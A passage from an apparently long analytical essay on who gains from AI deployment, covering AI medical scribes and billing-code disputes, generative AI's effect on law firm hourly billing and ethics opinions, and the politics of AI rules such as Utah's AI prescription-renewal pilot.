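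The logs may not capture much of the benefit. In the Los Angeles trial, DAX users saved almost no measurable time, yet their burnout and exhaustion scores improved about as much as those of Nabla users. Correcting a draft may be less tiring than writing a note from memory after a long clinic, even if it takes as long. The physicians knew whether they had a scribe, so some of the improvement could be due to enthusiasm for a new tool. Rebecca Mishuris, who co-led the five-centre study, also thinks the minutes saved are unlikely to explain all of the change in burnout, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*. A better test of the scribe's value to physicians would be how much pay they'd give up to keep it.

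An employer can take back this share by adding appointments. Medicare is less likely to take it back soon, because its efficiency adjustment exempts office visits.

### The dispute over coding

Health insurers say that scribes and related software are driving up their costs. At a Peterson Health Technology Institute workshop in January 2026, insurers described an immediate rise in coding intensity when providers switched on AI tools. Providers at the workshop agreed that coding intensity had gone up, but there was not yet good data for 2025, when many more doctors started using scribes, according to Axios.

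Billing levels clearly rose in earlier years, but the data don't show why. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* covers six large health systems that had announced their use of AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at level 4 or 5 rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for returning patients and by 12 to 20 points for new patients.

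Much of the increase at the six systems might have happened without scribes. The analysis has no comparison group, and scribes became common only near the end of the period. New rules in 2021 let doctors choose the billing level by the difficulty of their decisions or by total time, with less emphasis on the history and examination. In an earlier analysis by the same company, the share of level 4 visits across physicians' offices in general rose from 38.5 to 45.0 percent between 2018 and 2023.

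Insurers' most detailed evidence comes from hospital stays. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) analysed claims from Blue Cross Blue Shield plans with about 62 million members. Hospitals earn more for a stay if they record certain complications. The share of stays coded as complex rose from 46.8 percent in spring 2022 to 59.8 percent in early 2025 in the tenth of hospitals where it grew fastest. At the other hospitals, it rose by 4.2 percentage points.

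Wennberg and colleagues then looked at anaemia from blood loss after childbirth. In hospitals where this diagnosis grew fastest, it rose from 4.0 to 12.3 percent of maternity stays, while blood transfusions, a common treatment, rose only from 0.8 to 1.2 percent. One health plan audited maternity cases at a hospital system with extreme growth and found that fewer than a fifth met the clinical criteria for the diagnosis.

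This is good evidence of overbilling at that one system, but weaker evidence of it at the other fast-growing hospitals. Those hospitals started with about half the rate of anaemia diagnoses of the rest (4.0 percent against 7.9) and may partly have been catching up. Mild anaemia doesn't need a transfusion, so better records could add diagnoses without adding transfusions.

The analysis does not identify which hospitals used AI, so the link to AI depends on timing, which does not fit closely. More than half of the rise in complex stays at the fastest-growing hospitals had occurred by the end of 2023, although Wennberg and colleagues describe 2022–2023 as a period before significant AI adoption. The same caution applies to the totals in Open Minds' *BCBS Analysis Finds AI-Driven Coding Linked To $663 Million*, which reports $663 million in inpatient spending linked to AI coding tools and at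 least $1.67 billion in outpatient spending linked to more aggressive coding.

The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (August 2026) calls the claims about AI unsubstantiated and points to an ageing population and hospitals' legal duty to code correctly. Ageing may explain part of the rise in complex office visits, but it is a poor explanation for the anaemia diagnoses in new mothers.

Providers have a better argument about undercoding. Doctors in a hurry leave out old conditions and understate how hard a decision was, and Trilliant Health suggests that some deliberately bill low for fear of being accused of fraud. A scribe that records the whole conversation would correct this. Aslim and colleagues conclude that the additional complex visits in their study reflect care that physicians actually delivered. That is plausible, but they did not compare the bills with the visits, so their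 data can't rule out inflated coding. Denied claims did not rise at UCSF, but that doesn't rule it out either, since an insurer can pay a claim without checking it.

The Peterson institute points out that even perfectly accurate coding would raise spending. If doctors used to bill many level 4 visits at level 3, insurers and doctors negotiated their rates with those lower bills in mind. Billing those visits at level 4 without changing the rates makes the same care more expensive.

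### Insurers respond

Since October 2025, the insurer Cigna has automatically paid many level 4 and 5 claims one level lower unless the records clearly support the higher one, according to *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025). One of Aetna's Medicaid plans applies similar reviews. Other insurers use algorithms to compare a doctor's billing with that of colleagues who have similar patients. They also use AI to audit and deny claims, according to *AI Coding Dispute Intensifies as Payers Challenge Rising Hospital Charges* (Gale, 2026). Several insurers have paused or withdrawn such policies after doctors protested and state regulators scrutinized them.

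Broad rate cuts also lower the income of doctors who never bought a scribe. Suppose practices that account for half of an insurer's spending adopt scribes, and their bills rise by 4 percent. The insurer's spending goes up by 2 percent, so it cuts all its rates by about 2 percent. Practices with scribes now earn about 2 percent more than before, and the others earn about 2 percent less. If the others then buy scribes and the insurer cuts rates again, every practice is back to its original income, minus the subscription. The vendors keep their revenue, at least until free products like Doximity's force prices down.

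Small and rural providers are the most likely to adopt AI scribes and coding tools late. GAO, the audit office of Congress, notes that the cost of these tools and the technical support they need may prevent such practices from using them.

Insurers can also profit from fuller notes. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private plans a fixed amount for each member, and more for members with more recorded illnesses. Riverside Health in Virginia recorded 14 percent more of the diagnoses that count towards these payments after it adopted Abridge, according to vendor figures that Dai and colleagues cite. The plan receives the extra money first, and the doctor gets a share only if the contract provides for one. Medicare already reduces its payments to offset heavy coding by these plans, and could reduce them further.

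Participants in the Peterson workshop generally favoured lowering the price of visits to match the new coding. One proposal was to pay less for level 4 and 5 visits at practices where coding intensity suddenly jumps. A longer-term proposal was to revalue the billing codes to reflect the time and effort the work takes with AI.

### Telling better notes from inflated bills

An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would record every visit to a group of doctors but give AI drafts to only half of the doctors, chosen at random. Independent coders who didn't know which doctors had the drafts would listen to the recordings and decide the correct billing level for each visit.

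Suppose they put 55 percent of visits at level 4 or 5 in both groups, and doctors without drafts bill 48 percent at those levels. If doctors with drafts bill 54 percent, the scribe has mostly corrected undercoding. If they bill 62 percent, it has inflated the bills.

A doctor who knows that an extra question about an old illness can raise the billing level may start asking it, and the recording of the visit would then support the higher bill. Researchers would therefore also need to check whether the added diagnoses led to tests, prescriptions or follow-up, much as Wennberg and colleagues did with transfusions.

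For doctors who already use scribes, the most useful data would be claims from 2025 and 2026 matched to the date each doctor got access. Health systems have the dates and insurers have the claims, so neither can do this analysis fully alone. Dai and colleagues also recommend random audits that compare the audio with the signed note. But GAO warns that some products may not store recordings or transcripts at all, and the network that Aslim and colleagues studied keeps them for only 30 days, so the best evidence may be gone by the time an insurer questions a bill.

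## Generative AI and the law firm bill, 2023 to 2026

Software that ranked documents mainly replaced hours worked by contract attorneys. Generative AI can also research a point of law, summarise a contract or draft a pleading, work that large firms usually give to associates, their own junior lawyers. Paul Weiss, a large New York firm, began testing products such as Harvey, an AI system for lawyers, in 2023. Its lawyers now use them for everyday drafting and document analysis, according to Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026).

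Firms bill clients far more for an associate's hours than they pay the associate, and much of the difference goes to the partners who own the firm. Under hourly billing, a tool that shortens an associate's work reduces the partners' income.

### Ten hours become two

Lawyers bill in six-minute units, as Hoffman (2026) notes in *AI is the business-model shock law firms need*, so a ten-hour task is billed as 100 units. If AI cuts the task to two hours, the bill falls to 20 units. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI software, uses the same numbers to warn firms that they will have to raise their rates dramatically or lose revenue.

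Suppose a firm charges $800 an hour for an associate who costs it $150 an hour. For the software's work on a task, the vendor charges $50 and incurs a real cost of $10. The eight hours saved are worth $1,200 at the associate's cost to the firm, and subtracting the vendor's $10 cost leaves a gain of $1,190. The table shows how this gain is divided under four prices, using the accounting identity from the first section.

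| New price | Client's bill | Client's share | Vendor | Associate | Law firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate, $800 an hour | $1,600 | $6,400 | $40 | $0 | −$5,250 |
| Higher rate, $1,200 an hour | $2,400 | $5,600 | $40 | $0 | −$4,450 |
| Fixed fee at the old price | $8,000 | $0 | $40 | $0 | $1,150 |
| Lower fixed fee after bidding | $5,000 | $3,000 | $40 | $0 | −$1,850 |

Raising the rate by half barely helps the firm. To make the same profit on the task as before, it would have to charge $3,425 an hour. The client would still pay $1,150 less than the old bill, but few general counsel (companies' chief lawyers) would want to defend that rate to their finance departments.

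In the table, the firm neither pays for the eight freed hours nor earns anything from them. If it sells them to other clients at $800 an hour, it makes $5,200 after paying the associate, and its loss at the old rate shrinks to the $50 it spent on software. But it then needs five times as many tasks to fill ten hours. If there is no extra work, the firm still has to pay the associate for those hours and loses another $1,200. The associate gets eight free hours, which may be unwelcome if they have a yearly target of billable hours.

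### What lawyers may charge for

Ethics rules prevent a firm from billing for hours that AI saved. In Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA) told lawyers who charge by the hour to bill only for the time they actually spend. If drafting a pleading with AI takes 15 minutes, the lawyer may charge for those 15 minutes and the time spent reviewing the draft.

The ABA also said that if AI makes a task much faster, it "may be unreasonable" to charge the same flat fee as without it. Josten (2025), in *Is ABA Formal Opinion 512 off the mark?*, objects that a client could agree to a price, get a good result and then demand money back because the work was quick. Josten, who works for the law firm Honigman, also points out that judging a fee by time would favour a lawyer who writes out a will by hand over one who produces the same will with better technology.

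Those arguments are strong when the client is a bank that buys legal work every week and can compare offers, but weaker when the client is a person who buys one will in a lifetime and doesn't know whether it took the lawyer five hours or ten minutes. For that person, the reasonableness rule may be the only thing that lowers the price.

The Virginia State Bar's *Legal Ethics Opinion 1901* (2025), which the state's Supreme Court approved that November, favors lawyers. It says that charging the same non-hourly fee with AI as without it is "not per se unreasonable". The bar reasoned that using AI well takes skill, and that the market may lower prices over time without an ethics rule forcing lawyers to give up the benefit. Lawyers still have to explain the fee, particularly when the work took much less time than the client might expect. The two opinions don't strictly contradict each other, but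 a lawyer who charges $8,000 for two hours of work could justify the fee more easily in Virginia.

Other states have mostly stayed close to the ABA's position. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) allows lawyers who bill by the hour to charge for writing prompts and correcting the output, but only for the time they actually spend. The bar suggests flat fees for predictable work, priced competitively to reflect the time saved. Under Alabama's 2026 opinion, fees must still be reasonable when AI makes the work much faster, according to the National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026).

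Whether a firm can charge for the software itself depends on how the vendor prices it. The ABA treats a tool for general office use as overhead, like the firm's computers. If a vendor charges per use for work on one client's case, the lawyer can ordinarily pass on the actual cost. California makes the same distinction and allows a markup only with the client's informed written consent. According to a July 2026 newsletter of the Illinois State Bar Association, a lawyer may not divide the cost of a subscription among clients, and may charge for metered use only if its cost for a particular case can be isolated.

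A firm can therefore charge $800 for an associate's hour that costs it $150, but usually only $50 for software that costs it $50. Firms had the same reason to prefer contract attorneys over review software. If the vendor in the example charges per use, the firm can pass the $50 on to the client, which reduces the firm's loss at the old hourly rate to $5,200. If the vendor charges a subscription, the firm pays for the software itself.

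### When the other side pays

English courts usually order the loser of a civil case to pay the winner's reasonable costs, so an opponent who never agreed to the price may end up paying it. *AI and Legal Costs* (Lee, 2026) describes an appeal by two tenants in their seventies against their housing association over whether it could use their electricity charge to pay for electricity in communal facilities. They could not get legal aid or afford advice, so they borrowed from a relative and paid £124 a month for a year, or £1,488, for an AI tool that found authorities and helped prepare their submissions.

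The tenants won, and on 19 November 2026 the High Court allowed them to recover the cost of their subscription from the association, as Rose (2026) also reports in *Court allows successful LiPs to recover cost of AI legal research tool*. ("LiPs" are litigants in person, people who represent themselves.) The judge substantially reduced their claim for their own time. The tenants had bought the subscription specifically for this case, but a law firm's subscription usually serves many clients, so the ruling gives only weak support to a firm that wants an opponent to pay part of its subscription.

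Two other courts considered whether AI should reduce the cost of the other side's lawyers. Earlier in 2026, a judge in the English Patents Court refused to treat expected savings from AI as a reason to cut a defendant's budget for disclosure (the English term for discovery). On 30 October, a US federal appeals court heard a similar argument from losing plaintiffs, who said the winners' legal fees should have been lower because their lawyers had used AI and online research tools. The court rejected the argument for lack of evidence.

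A party that wants a discount has to show which tasks AI sped up and by how much. The other side's law firm holds most of that information and has no reason to volunteer it.

### Rates, hours and profits

Large firms have done well since generative AI arrived. Citi surveyed them in 2025 and found modest demand for their work but gains in practices such as litigation, bankruptcy and investment management, according to Bloomberg Government's *Law Firms Eye Mergers Amid Modest Demand, Citi Finds*.

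Associates at the largest US firms cost clients an average of $798 an hour in 2026, up 33 percent since 2023, and partners' rates rose by 29 percent. Those figures come from the legal technology company Persuit, as reported in eDiscovery Today's *Wall Street Banks Challenge the Billable Hour Model* (2026). The increase for associates is about 10 percent a year, far ahead of inflation.

Profit per lawyer at the 100 largest firms has also grown, by nearly 54 percent since 2019, according to figures quoted by the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession. After inflation, the increase is between a fifth and a quarter, and some of it came before firms had any generative AI. About 90 percent of legal spending still goes through hourly billing.

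Clients clearly haven't forced firms to give up income on any large scale. It is harder to tell whether firms have captured gains from AI, because rates also rise for other reasons, including the large pay packages firms offer to poach each other's star partners.

Citi's survey suggests that the gain was small in 2025. If AI had cut the time spent on each case by 10 percent, firms would have needed about 11 percent more work to keep their lawyers as busy as before. Demand did not grow that much, yet most large firms planned to employ more associates. Either AI had not yet shortened much billable work, or lawyers filled the time with more research and drafts for the same clients.

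Surveys of lawyers suggest larger savings. LexisNexis, which sells legal AI, found in February 2026 that more than half of the lawyers who use AI tools work faster with them. Legal professionals surveyed by Thomson Reuters in 2025 expected AI to save each of them nearly 240 hours a year.

Suppose an associate who used to bill 1,800 hours now bills 240 fewer. The firm would need a 15 percent higher rate to keep its revenue, but rates rose by more than twice that, according to Persuit's figures. A client buying the same work would therefore pay about 15 percent more in 2026 than in 2023, despite the saved time. This estimate of the time saved is generous, because 240 hours was an expectation and some of those hours would never have been billable. The total bills for similar cases before and after firms adopted AI would be better evidence, and large clients could compile them from their own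 invoices.

### The banks ask for a share

According to Thomson Reuters, more than 80 percent of senior corporate lawyers do not require their outside firms to use AI, but clients have begun to ask about it. The financial news service 9fin quotes a restructuring partner as saying that questions about AI savings are in "almost every pitch I see".

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that three Wall Street banks were demanding a share of their law firms' savings from AI. Goldman Sachs asked its law firms how much time AI was saving them. Citigroup began inviting firms to bid for work and explain their AI savings in the bid. "Our expectation is for costs to come down significantly per transaction," said Adam Meshel, Citigroup's global head of legal, as quoted in HCAMag's *AI is threatening to disrupt this profession's pay*. Morgan Stanley's general counsel, Eric Grossman, said that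 by the end of 2026 the bank would put most of its outside legal work up for competitive bids and pay for it through arrangements such as fixed fees.

Asking a firm how much time AI saved is less promising than collecting bids from several firms. Thomson Reuters reports in another article that clients now want proof of savings on particular matters, and that most firms can't provide hard data. No two lawsuits or mergers are alike, so even an honest firm may not know how long one would have taken without AI. A bank that collects bids doesn't need to know, because a firm that can do the work in two hours can afford to underbid the others.

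Grossman said that firms could stay as profitable by using AI to handle more matters and reduce costs. This is roughly right in the example. The firm used to make a profit of $6,500 on the task, which took ten hours. The task now takes two hours, and the firm makes a profit of $4,650 at the $5,000 fixed fee. It needs only 40 percent more tasks to earn the same total profit as before. If it kept billing at $800 an hour, it would need more than five times as many tasks as before.

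But those 1.4 tasks take only 2.8 hours of an associate's time instead of ten, so the partners could earn as much as before with far fewer associates. And if every firm bid for 40 percent more work, they couldn't all get it unless clients bought much more legal advice.

The change to fixed fees has barely started. Almost half of large firms told Citi's law firm banking group that AI had already affected their pricing. Gretta Rusanow, the group's head of advisory services, said the group had not yet seen a formal shift across whole firms. She expects fixed fees for routine work and hourly billing for complex work. Firms would then keep the higher price on work where clients find it hardest to tell how long it should take.

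Clients can also do the work themselves. Ford's general counsel, Steven Croley, told the Financial Times that the company is hiring more in-house lawyers and using outside firms less where AI makes this cheaper. Thomson Reuters reports that 52 percent of corporate counsel plan to handle more work themselves within five years. *Law firms' billing model faces disruption as clients turn to AI* (Harris-Davison, 2026) describes the same trend among corporate clients of British firms.

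An in-house lawyer who also costs $150 an hour could do the two-hour task for $350 including software, compared with $1,600 at the outside firm's hourly rate. A company could save money this way before AI, but only if it had a lawyer with ten hours to spare, and two spare hours are much easier to find. The company is then both payer and intermediary, like the Swedish regions that employ their own radiologists, so no outside firm can keep the saving.

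### Checking, risk and the price of progress

Newton and Dumont of Project Counsel Media, quoted in eDiscovery Today, think the banks are asking for too much. They compare the request to asking for a discount because lawyers had replaced typewriters with word processors. The comparison is weak because hourly bills mostly covered lawyers' thinking and drafting. Faster typing didn't remove many of those hours, but generative AI does some of the drafting itself.

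Firms have a better argument when they point to the time spent checking AI's work. AI can invent court cases, and California's guidance requires a lawyer to review everything it produces for a court. If checking turns the two-hour task into a five-hour one, the bill at $800 an hour is $4,000 and the client's saving falls from 80 percent to 50. That justifies a smaller discount but not refusing one, because a client billed by the hour already pays for the checking.

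A firm is also liable for mistakes, however little time the work took. If AI adds a one in 1,000 chance of an error that costs $1 million, the firm needs another $1,000 per task to cover the expected loss. Only the additional risk should count, since tired associates also make mistakes. Insurers will eventually have figures on this from their malpractice claims.

The cost of the technology is a weaker justification for higher rates. LawFuel's *BigLaw Spent a Fortune on AI. It Still Bills by the Hour* (2026) reports that law firms increased technology spending by 9.7 percent as they put record sums into AI through 2025. That growth started from a small base. Early in AI adoption, Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Here Is How Big Law Is Preparing to Pay*, estimated that firms might be spending up to 0.5 percent of revenue on it. Even if that share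 had doubled since, firms could have covered the increase by raising rates half a percent.

A&O Shearman, a firm with headquarters in London and New York, has committed much more, $1.1 billion. Most of it is lawyers' time rather than cash, according to LawFuel's *A&O Shearman’s $1.1bn AI Bet Is Paid Mostly in Billable Hours* (2026). Using an hour priced at $800 costs a firm $800 in lost fees only if a client would have bought that hour. Otherwise it costs only the salary, which the firm would have paid anyway.

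Clients' use of AI can also create work for lawyers. Some clients now send long AI-written memos and arguments, which someone at the firm has to read. LawFuel's *The AI-Armed Client Sees Lawyers Rewriting Their Fee Agreements* (2026) describes how some firms have added fees for this to their client agreements. If a lawyer charges $800 an hour, a client may pay $400 for the half hour it takes to read a 30-page memo that cost nothing to generate.

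### Fewer beginners

Associates have captured little of the saving so far. Their billing rates have risen by a third, but the firm collects that money, and salaries don't rise automatically with rates. HCAMag cites a PwC estimate that workers with AI skills in professional services earn 67 percent more than others in comparable roles. The estimate covers many occupations besides law, and employers may be paying for other abilities that tend to come with AI skills.

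Hiring plans suggest that firms still want lawyers but are less keen to train new ones. In the Citi survey, 86 percent of large firms planned to employ more associates over the next two years, but only 37 percent planned larger classes through 2027 for the summer internships that supply most of their new graduates. Firms can add associates without expanding these classes by hiring lawyers with a few years of experience from other firms, but only as long as someone else trains the beginners.

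A report by Citi and Hildebrandt Consulting also found firms considering fewer junior roles over the coming decade, according to Mealey's *Law Firms' Junior Roles At Risk From AI, Report Says*. Clifford Chance, one of the largest international firms, gave its growing use of AI as one reason for job cuts it announced in 2025. Employers sometimes blame AI rather than admit they hired too many people, so a single announcement is weak evidence that AI is reducing law firm jobs.

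### What the software costs

Lambert estimated that firms pay $50 to $350 a month per lawyer for AI tools, or $600 to $4,200 a year. At the average associate's rate of $798 an hour, a firm recovers the annual cost of the cheapest tool in 45 minutes of billing and that of the most expensive in a little over five hours. AZA, a Houston trial firm, has bought access for about three quarters of its lawyers and treats the cost as overhead for now, as Killelea reports in *AI, Billing Emerge as Crossroads for Texas Law Firms and Clients*.

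Vendors seem to get a small part of the value if the tools work as well as lawyers expect. A subscription at $350 a month that saves 240 hours a year costs $17.50 per hour saved, about 12 percent of what the associate's time costs the firm in the example. If it saves only 24 hours, it costs $175 per hour saved, which is more than the associate's time costs. Because the fee is fixed, the vendor's share depends heavily on how much lawyers use the tool.

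This gives vendors a reason to sell as many subscriptions as possible, including to lawyers who will rarely log in. Law360's *Law Firms Push Back On AI Vendors' All-Or-Nothing Pricing* reports that Porzio Bromberg & Newman, a 110-lawyer firm, wanted a generative AI platform for a handful of its lawyers, and the vendor told it to pay for all 110 or get nothing. At $200 per person per month, five subscriptions would cost $12,000 a year and 110 would cost $264,000.

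A vendor can insist on such terms only while the customer has no good alternative. Several firms told Law360 that they were testing multiple legal products at once, or trying cheaper tools not designed for lawyers. If general-purpose models do most of what a firm needs, legal software vendors will find it hard to charge much more than the developers of those models do. The vendors can still charge for access to legal databases, security and integration with a firm's existing systems.

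### Reading without reviewers

Generative AI can also review the documents that people would still have to read in technology-assisted review. A lawyer describes in writing what counts as relevant, and the model classifies each document and can generate an explanation. Lawyers check a sample and look more closely at documents that may be privileged.

In the earlier example, 100,000 of the million documents were above the cutoff. Contract attorneys read them in 2,000 hours, and the client paid $200,000, or $2 a document. Suppose a vendor instead charges 25 cents a document for this reading, and the firm passes the charge on at cost. A senior lawyer then reads 2,400 of the documents to check the results, which takes 48 hours and costs the client $19,200. If wages are the same as before and k is the vendor's real cost for the project, the gain divides as follows.

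| Share of the gain | 100,000 documents |
|---|---|
| Client | $155,800 |
| Vendor | $25,000 − k |
| Practitioners | $0 |
| Law firm and staffing agency | −$128,000 |
| **Total gain** | **$52,800 − k** |

The client would save money at any price up to about $1.80 a document, even though the reviewer earned only 60 cents for reading it. A vendor without serious rivals could therefore charge more than the reviewer's wage, because the client compares the vendor's price with the marked-up hourly rate. Competition should eventually push the price towards the cost of running the model, which is probably a few cents at most for an ordinary email. The client would get most of that reduction too, since the firm can't normally mark up the vendor's charge.

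Contract attorneys lose the most. Ranking had already removed nine tenths of their work on this project, and generative review removes the rest, along with $60,000 in pay. The zero in the table again assumes that they find other work at the same wage. Staffing agencies employ them, so law firms' hiring figures would not show a collapse in this kind of work. Someone still has to check the model's decisions, but here that takes 48 hours, and the firm assigns the task to a senior lawyer who knows the case.

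## The politics of deployment, from slide limits to AI prescribing

Partners in a law firm can decide how quickly to adopt AI. In medicine, a vendor or hospital often needs a rule change first, such as a new billing code or permission to skip a step reserved for a licensed person, and anyone who stands to gain or lose can lobby over that change. A common explanation of the sides people take is that each group supports the tools that will make it money and opposes the ones that won't.

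The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake will organise, while a large group whose members each have a little at stake usually won't, even if its total loss is greater. Medicare's payment for CAD fits this pattern well. By the estimate given earlier, CAD cost about $260 million in 2004, or a little over $2 per American household, an amount few people would write to Congress to save. R2, which lobbied for the payment, had far more at stake and later sold for $220 million.

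Financial self-interest is also consistent with doctors' opposition to the efficiency adjustment and hospitals' defence of their rising bills. The American College of Radiology's position is harder to explain this way, because it opposed the CAD payment even though its members would collect part of it. But it also wanted a general rise in mammography fees, which might have been worth more to them. Self-interest explains very little if it can account for both support and opposition, so a fair test would work out who gains from a tool before looking at who supports it. Utah's experiment with AI prescribing makes that possible.

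Groups also have reasons for their positions that have little to do with their share of the gain. Cytotechnologists benefit from a limit on slides because it keeps them scarce, but screeners in two small studies also called fewer slides abnormal when they sped up, so the argument for a limit may be correct even though it is self-interested. A radiologist who signs 120 reports a day instead of 80 can be sued over 40 more of them, and may object to that even if the software makes fewer mistakes than people do. Some doctors also see judgment as the core of their profession and dislike handing it over. A survey could help separate that dislike from concern about money by asking them whether they would still object if their income were guaranteed.

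### Codes, caps and signatures

Vendors mostly ask for separate payment. Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, and Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, introduced the Health Tech Investment Act in April 2025. It would keep AI services in Medicare's new-technology price bands for at least five years, and AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, supports it. Supporters argue that hospitals won't buy tools Medicare doesn't pay for, so patients will go without them. That may be true of some good products, but separate payment helped put CAD into most American practices before anyone had shown that it worked there.

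A cap on output usually protects the workers it covers, but it can also benefit a vendor. A slide reviewed on Hologic's Genius system counts as half a slide towards the daily limit, so the limit is a reason to buy the system.

Professional groups tend to ask for rules requiring a licensed person to make or sign the decision. A California law in force since January 2025 bars health insurers from using software alone to deny care as medically unnecessary, and requires a physician or another qualified clinician to decide. The California Medical Association sponsored the law, which benefits its members by protecting their patients from automated refusals and making it more expensive for insurers to refuse the doctors' claims. Illinois went further in August 2025 and banned AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, although therapists may still use it for paperwork. The state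 chapter of the National Association of Social Workers supported that law.

The safety argument for requiring a signature depends on the signer reviewing the case. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's description of its process. A rule that requires a signature but not a minimum amount of attention can preserve the professional's fee while doing little for the patient. Regulators could test reviewers by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many they catch.

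### Reading images without a radiologist

Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospital system, told a Crain's New York Business panel in March 2026 that AI could already replace many radiologists if regulators allowed it. He suggested that software could read the images first and radiologists could check the abnormal ones. Mohammed Suhail, a California radiologist, replied in Radiology Business that having AI read images alone would immediately harm patients.

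Medicare pays about $25 for the physician's work in reading a screening mammogram. At the Swedish pace of 50 an hour and $3 a minute, each reading costs $3.60 in radiologist time. If a hospital could skip the reading and still bill for it, the hospital and its software vendor would have the whole $25 to divide. If Medicare stopped paying for readings that no physician had done, a hospital that collects the fee would save $3.60 but lose $25. Hospital leaders who want permission to leave out the radiologist will therefore care a great deal about who gets the fee once the radiologist is gone.

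The best trial evidence, from Sweden's MASAI trial, doesn't settle the safety question. At least one radiologist read every examination, so the trial can't show how many cancers the software would miss on its own. A direct test would randomly assign women with the lowest risk scores to AI alone or to a radiologist with AI, and then count the cancers diagnosed before the next screening. Such cancers are rare in low-risk women, so the trial would need to be very large. Until someone runs one, radiologists have good grounds to object to a general change, even though they also have fees to protect.

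### Who may own the firm

Most American states forbid people who aren't lawyers to own a law firm or share its fees. The bar argues that an outside investor might press lawyers to put profit ahead of their clients. Under the rule, a company with good legal software usually has to sell it to lawyers, who may lose revenue by using it.

Utah began allowing outside owners of law firms in a supervised trial in 2020. Arizona abolished its ban on outside ownership at the start of 2021, and in February 2025 it licensed a law firm owned by the accounting firm KPMG. In the earlier example, AI cut a ten-hour task to two hours, and a law firm that kept its hourly rate lost $5,250. A new company that owned both the software and the law firm would have no existing hourly revenue to protect. It could charge $1,600 for the task, pay the associate $300, and still make a good profit.

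In 2022, researchers at Stanford Law School looked at the early results in both states and found little sign of harm to consumers. That is mildly reassuring, but they had only about two years of data, and complaints are a weak measure of the quality of legal work because many clients can't tell when it is bad.

Many states have similar limits on who may own a medical practice, and Oregon tightened its limits in 2025. The evidence for caution is stronger in medicine. Kannan, Bruch and Song reported in *JAMA* in 2023 that after private equity firms bought hospitals, hospital-acquired complications there rose by about 25 percent relative to other hospitals. They studied whole hospitals and general cost-cutting, so the result is weak evidence about a software company that owns a clinic.

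### Renewing a prescription for $4

Utah has gone furthest in letting AI do work reserved for doctors. Its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024, which can temporarily waive state rules for one company if the agency that enforces them agrees. In October 2025 the office signed an agreement with Doctronic, a start-up whose AI renews existing prescriptions, and the service opened in January 2026. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how a renewal works.

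1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label.
2. Doctronic checks a prescription database for a more recent prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, the case goes to a clinician.
3. The AI asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent laboratory tests.
4. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy, labelled as coming from an AI system. Otherwise a physician takes over.

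The list of about 190 drugs covers common conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and leaves out controlled substances. The AI can't start a patient on a new drug or change a dose. Patients pay $4 per renewal, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an account of the pilot by the law firm Dinsmore.

Who gains depends on what the patient's own doctor would have done. Suppose the doctor's time is worth $2 a minute. Some doctors would renew the prescription in three minutes and charge nothing, while others would ask for a 20-minute visit, for which Medicare pays about $87. The table uses the accounting identity from the first section, where k is Doctronic's real cost, including the physicians it employs.

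| Share of the gain, per renewal | Doctor would have renewed without a visit | Doctor would have required a visit |
|---|---|---|
| Patient and insurer | −$4 | $83 |
| Doctronic | $4 − k | $4 − k |
| Patient's own doctor or practice | $6 | −$47 |
| **Total gain** | **$6 − k** | **$40 − k** |

In the first case, the patient pays for something that used to be free, and the doctor saves three minutes without paying anything. In the second, the patient and insurer save a lot and the practice loses money, unless it has a waiting list and can fill the empty slot. The table leaves out the value of anything the doctor would have noticed during the visit.

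Doctronic's own profit depends on how many renewals the rules require its physicians to review. A three-minute check by one of its physicians costs $6, so the company loses at least $2 on each renewal checked, and there is no overall gain in the first column. If physicians check only a tenth of renewals, the average review cost falls to 60 cents per renewal.

Under the original agreement, Doctronic's physicians had to approve renewals for the first 250 patients in advance, review the next 1,000 afterwards, and then check 5 to 10 percent each month. The state has since lengthened the first stage. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now has to reach 250 filled prescriptions separately, and the office must approve the move to the next stage. Doctronic's list has at least nine classes of drugs. If those are the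 groups, its physicians must approve at least 2,250 renewals before the whole list can move on.

### The medical board objects

If doctors followed only their financial interests, many should have welcomed the pilot. Doctronic's proposal argues that renewals take up a lot of doctors' time and contribute to burnout. The pilot would relieve doctors who renew without a visit of unpaid work, though those who require visits had more financial reason to object.

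On 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the state's medical licensing board, eight physicians and three physician assistants, asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. It said a clinician must reassess the patient for every refill, and that people who keep refilling without assessment may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. It also accused the state of letting AI or financial motives override safety.

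The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Officials denied having any financial interest in the outcome and refused to suspend the pilot, because a physician was still approving every renewal. They also told the board that it should have discussed the letter in a public meeting.

The main disagreement is about which standard of care the AI should have to match. The board described a careful reassessment at every refill. Doctronic's proposal says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If that is right, software that asks eight sets of questions might be safer than ordinary practice but still fall short of the board's description. In May the state considered whether to require that Doctronic have access to patients' existing health records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence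 Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compared the information available in the pilot with what clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription.

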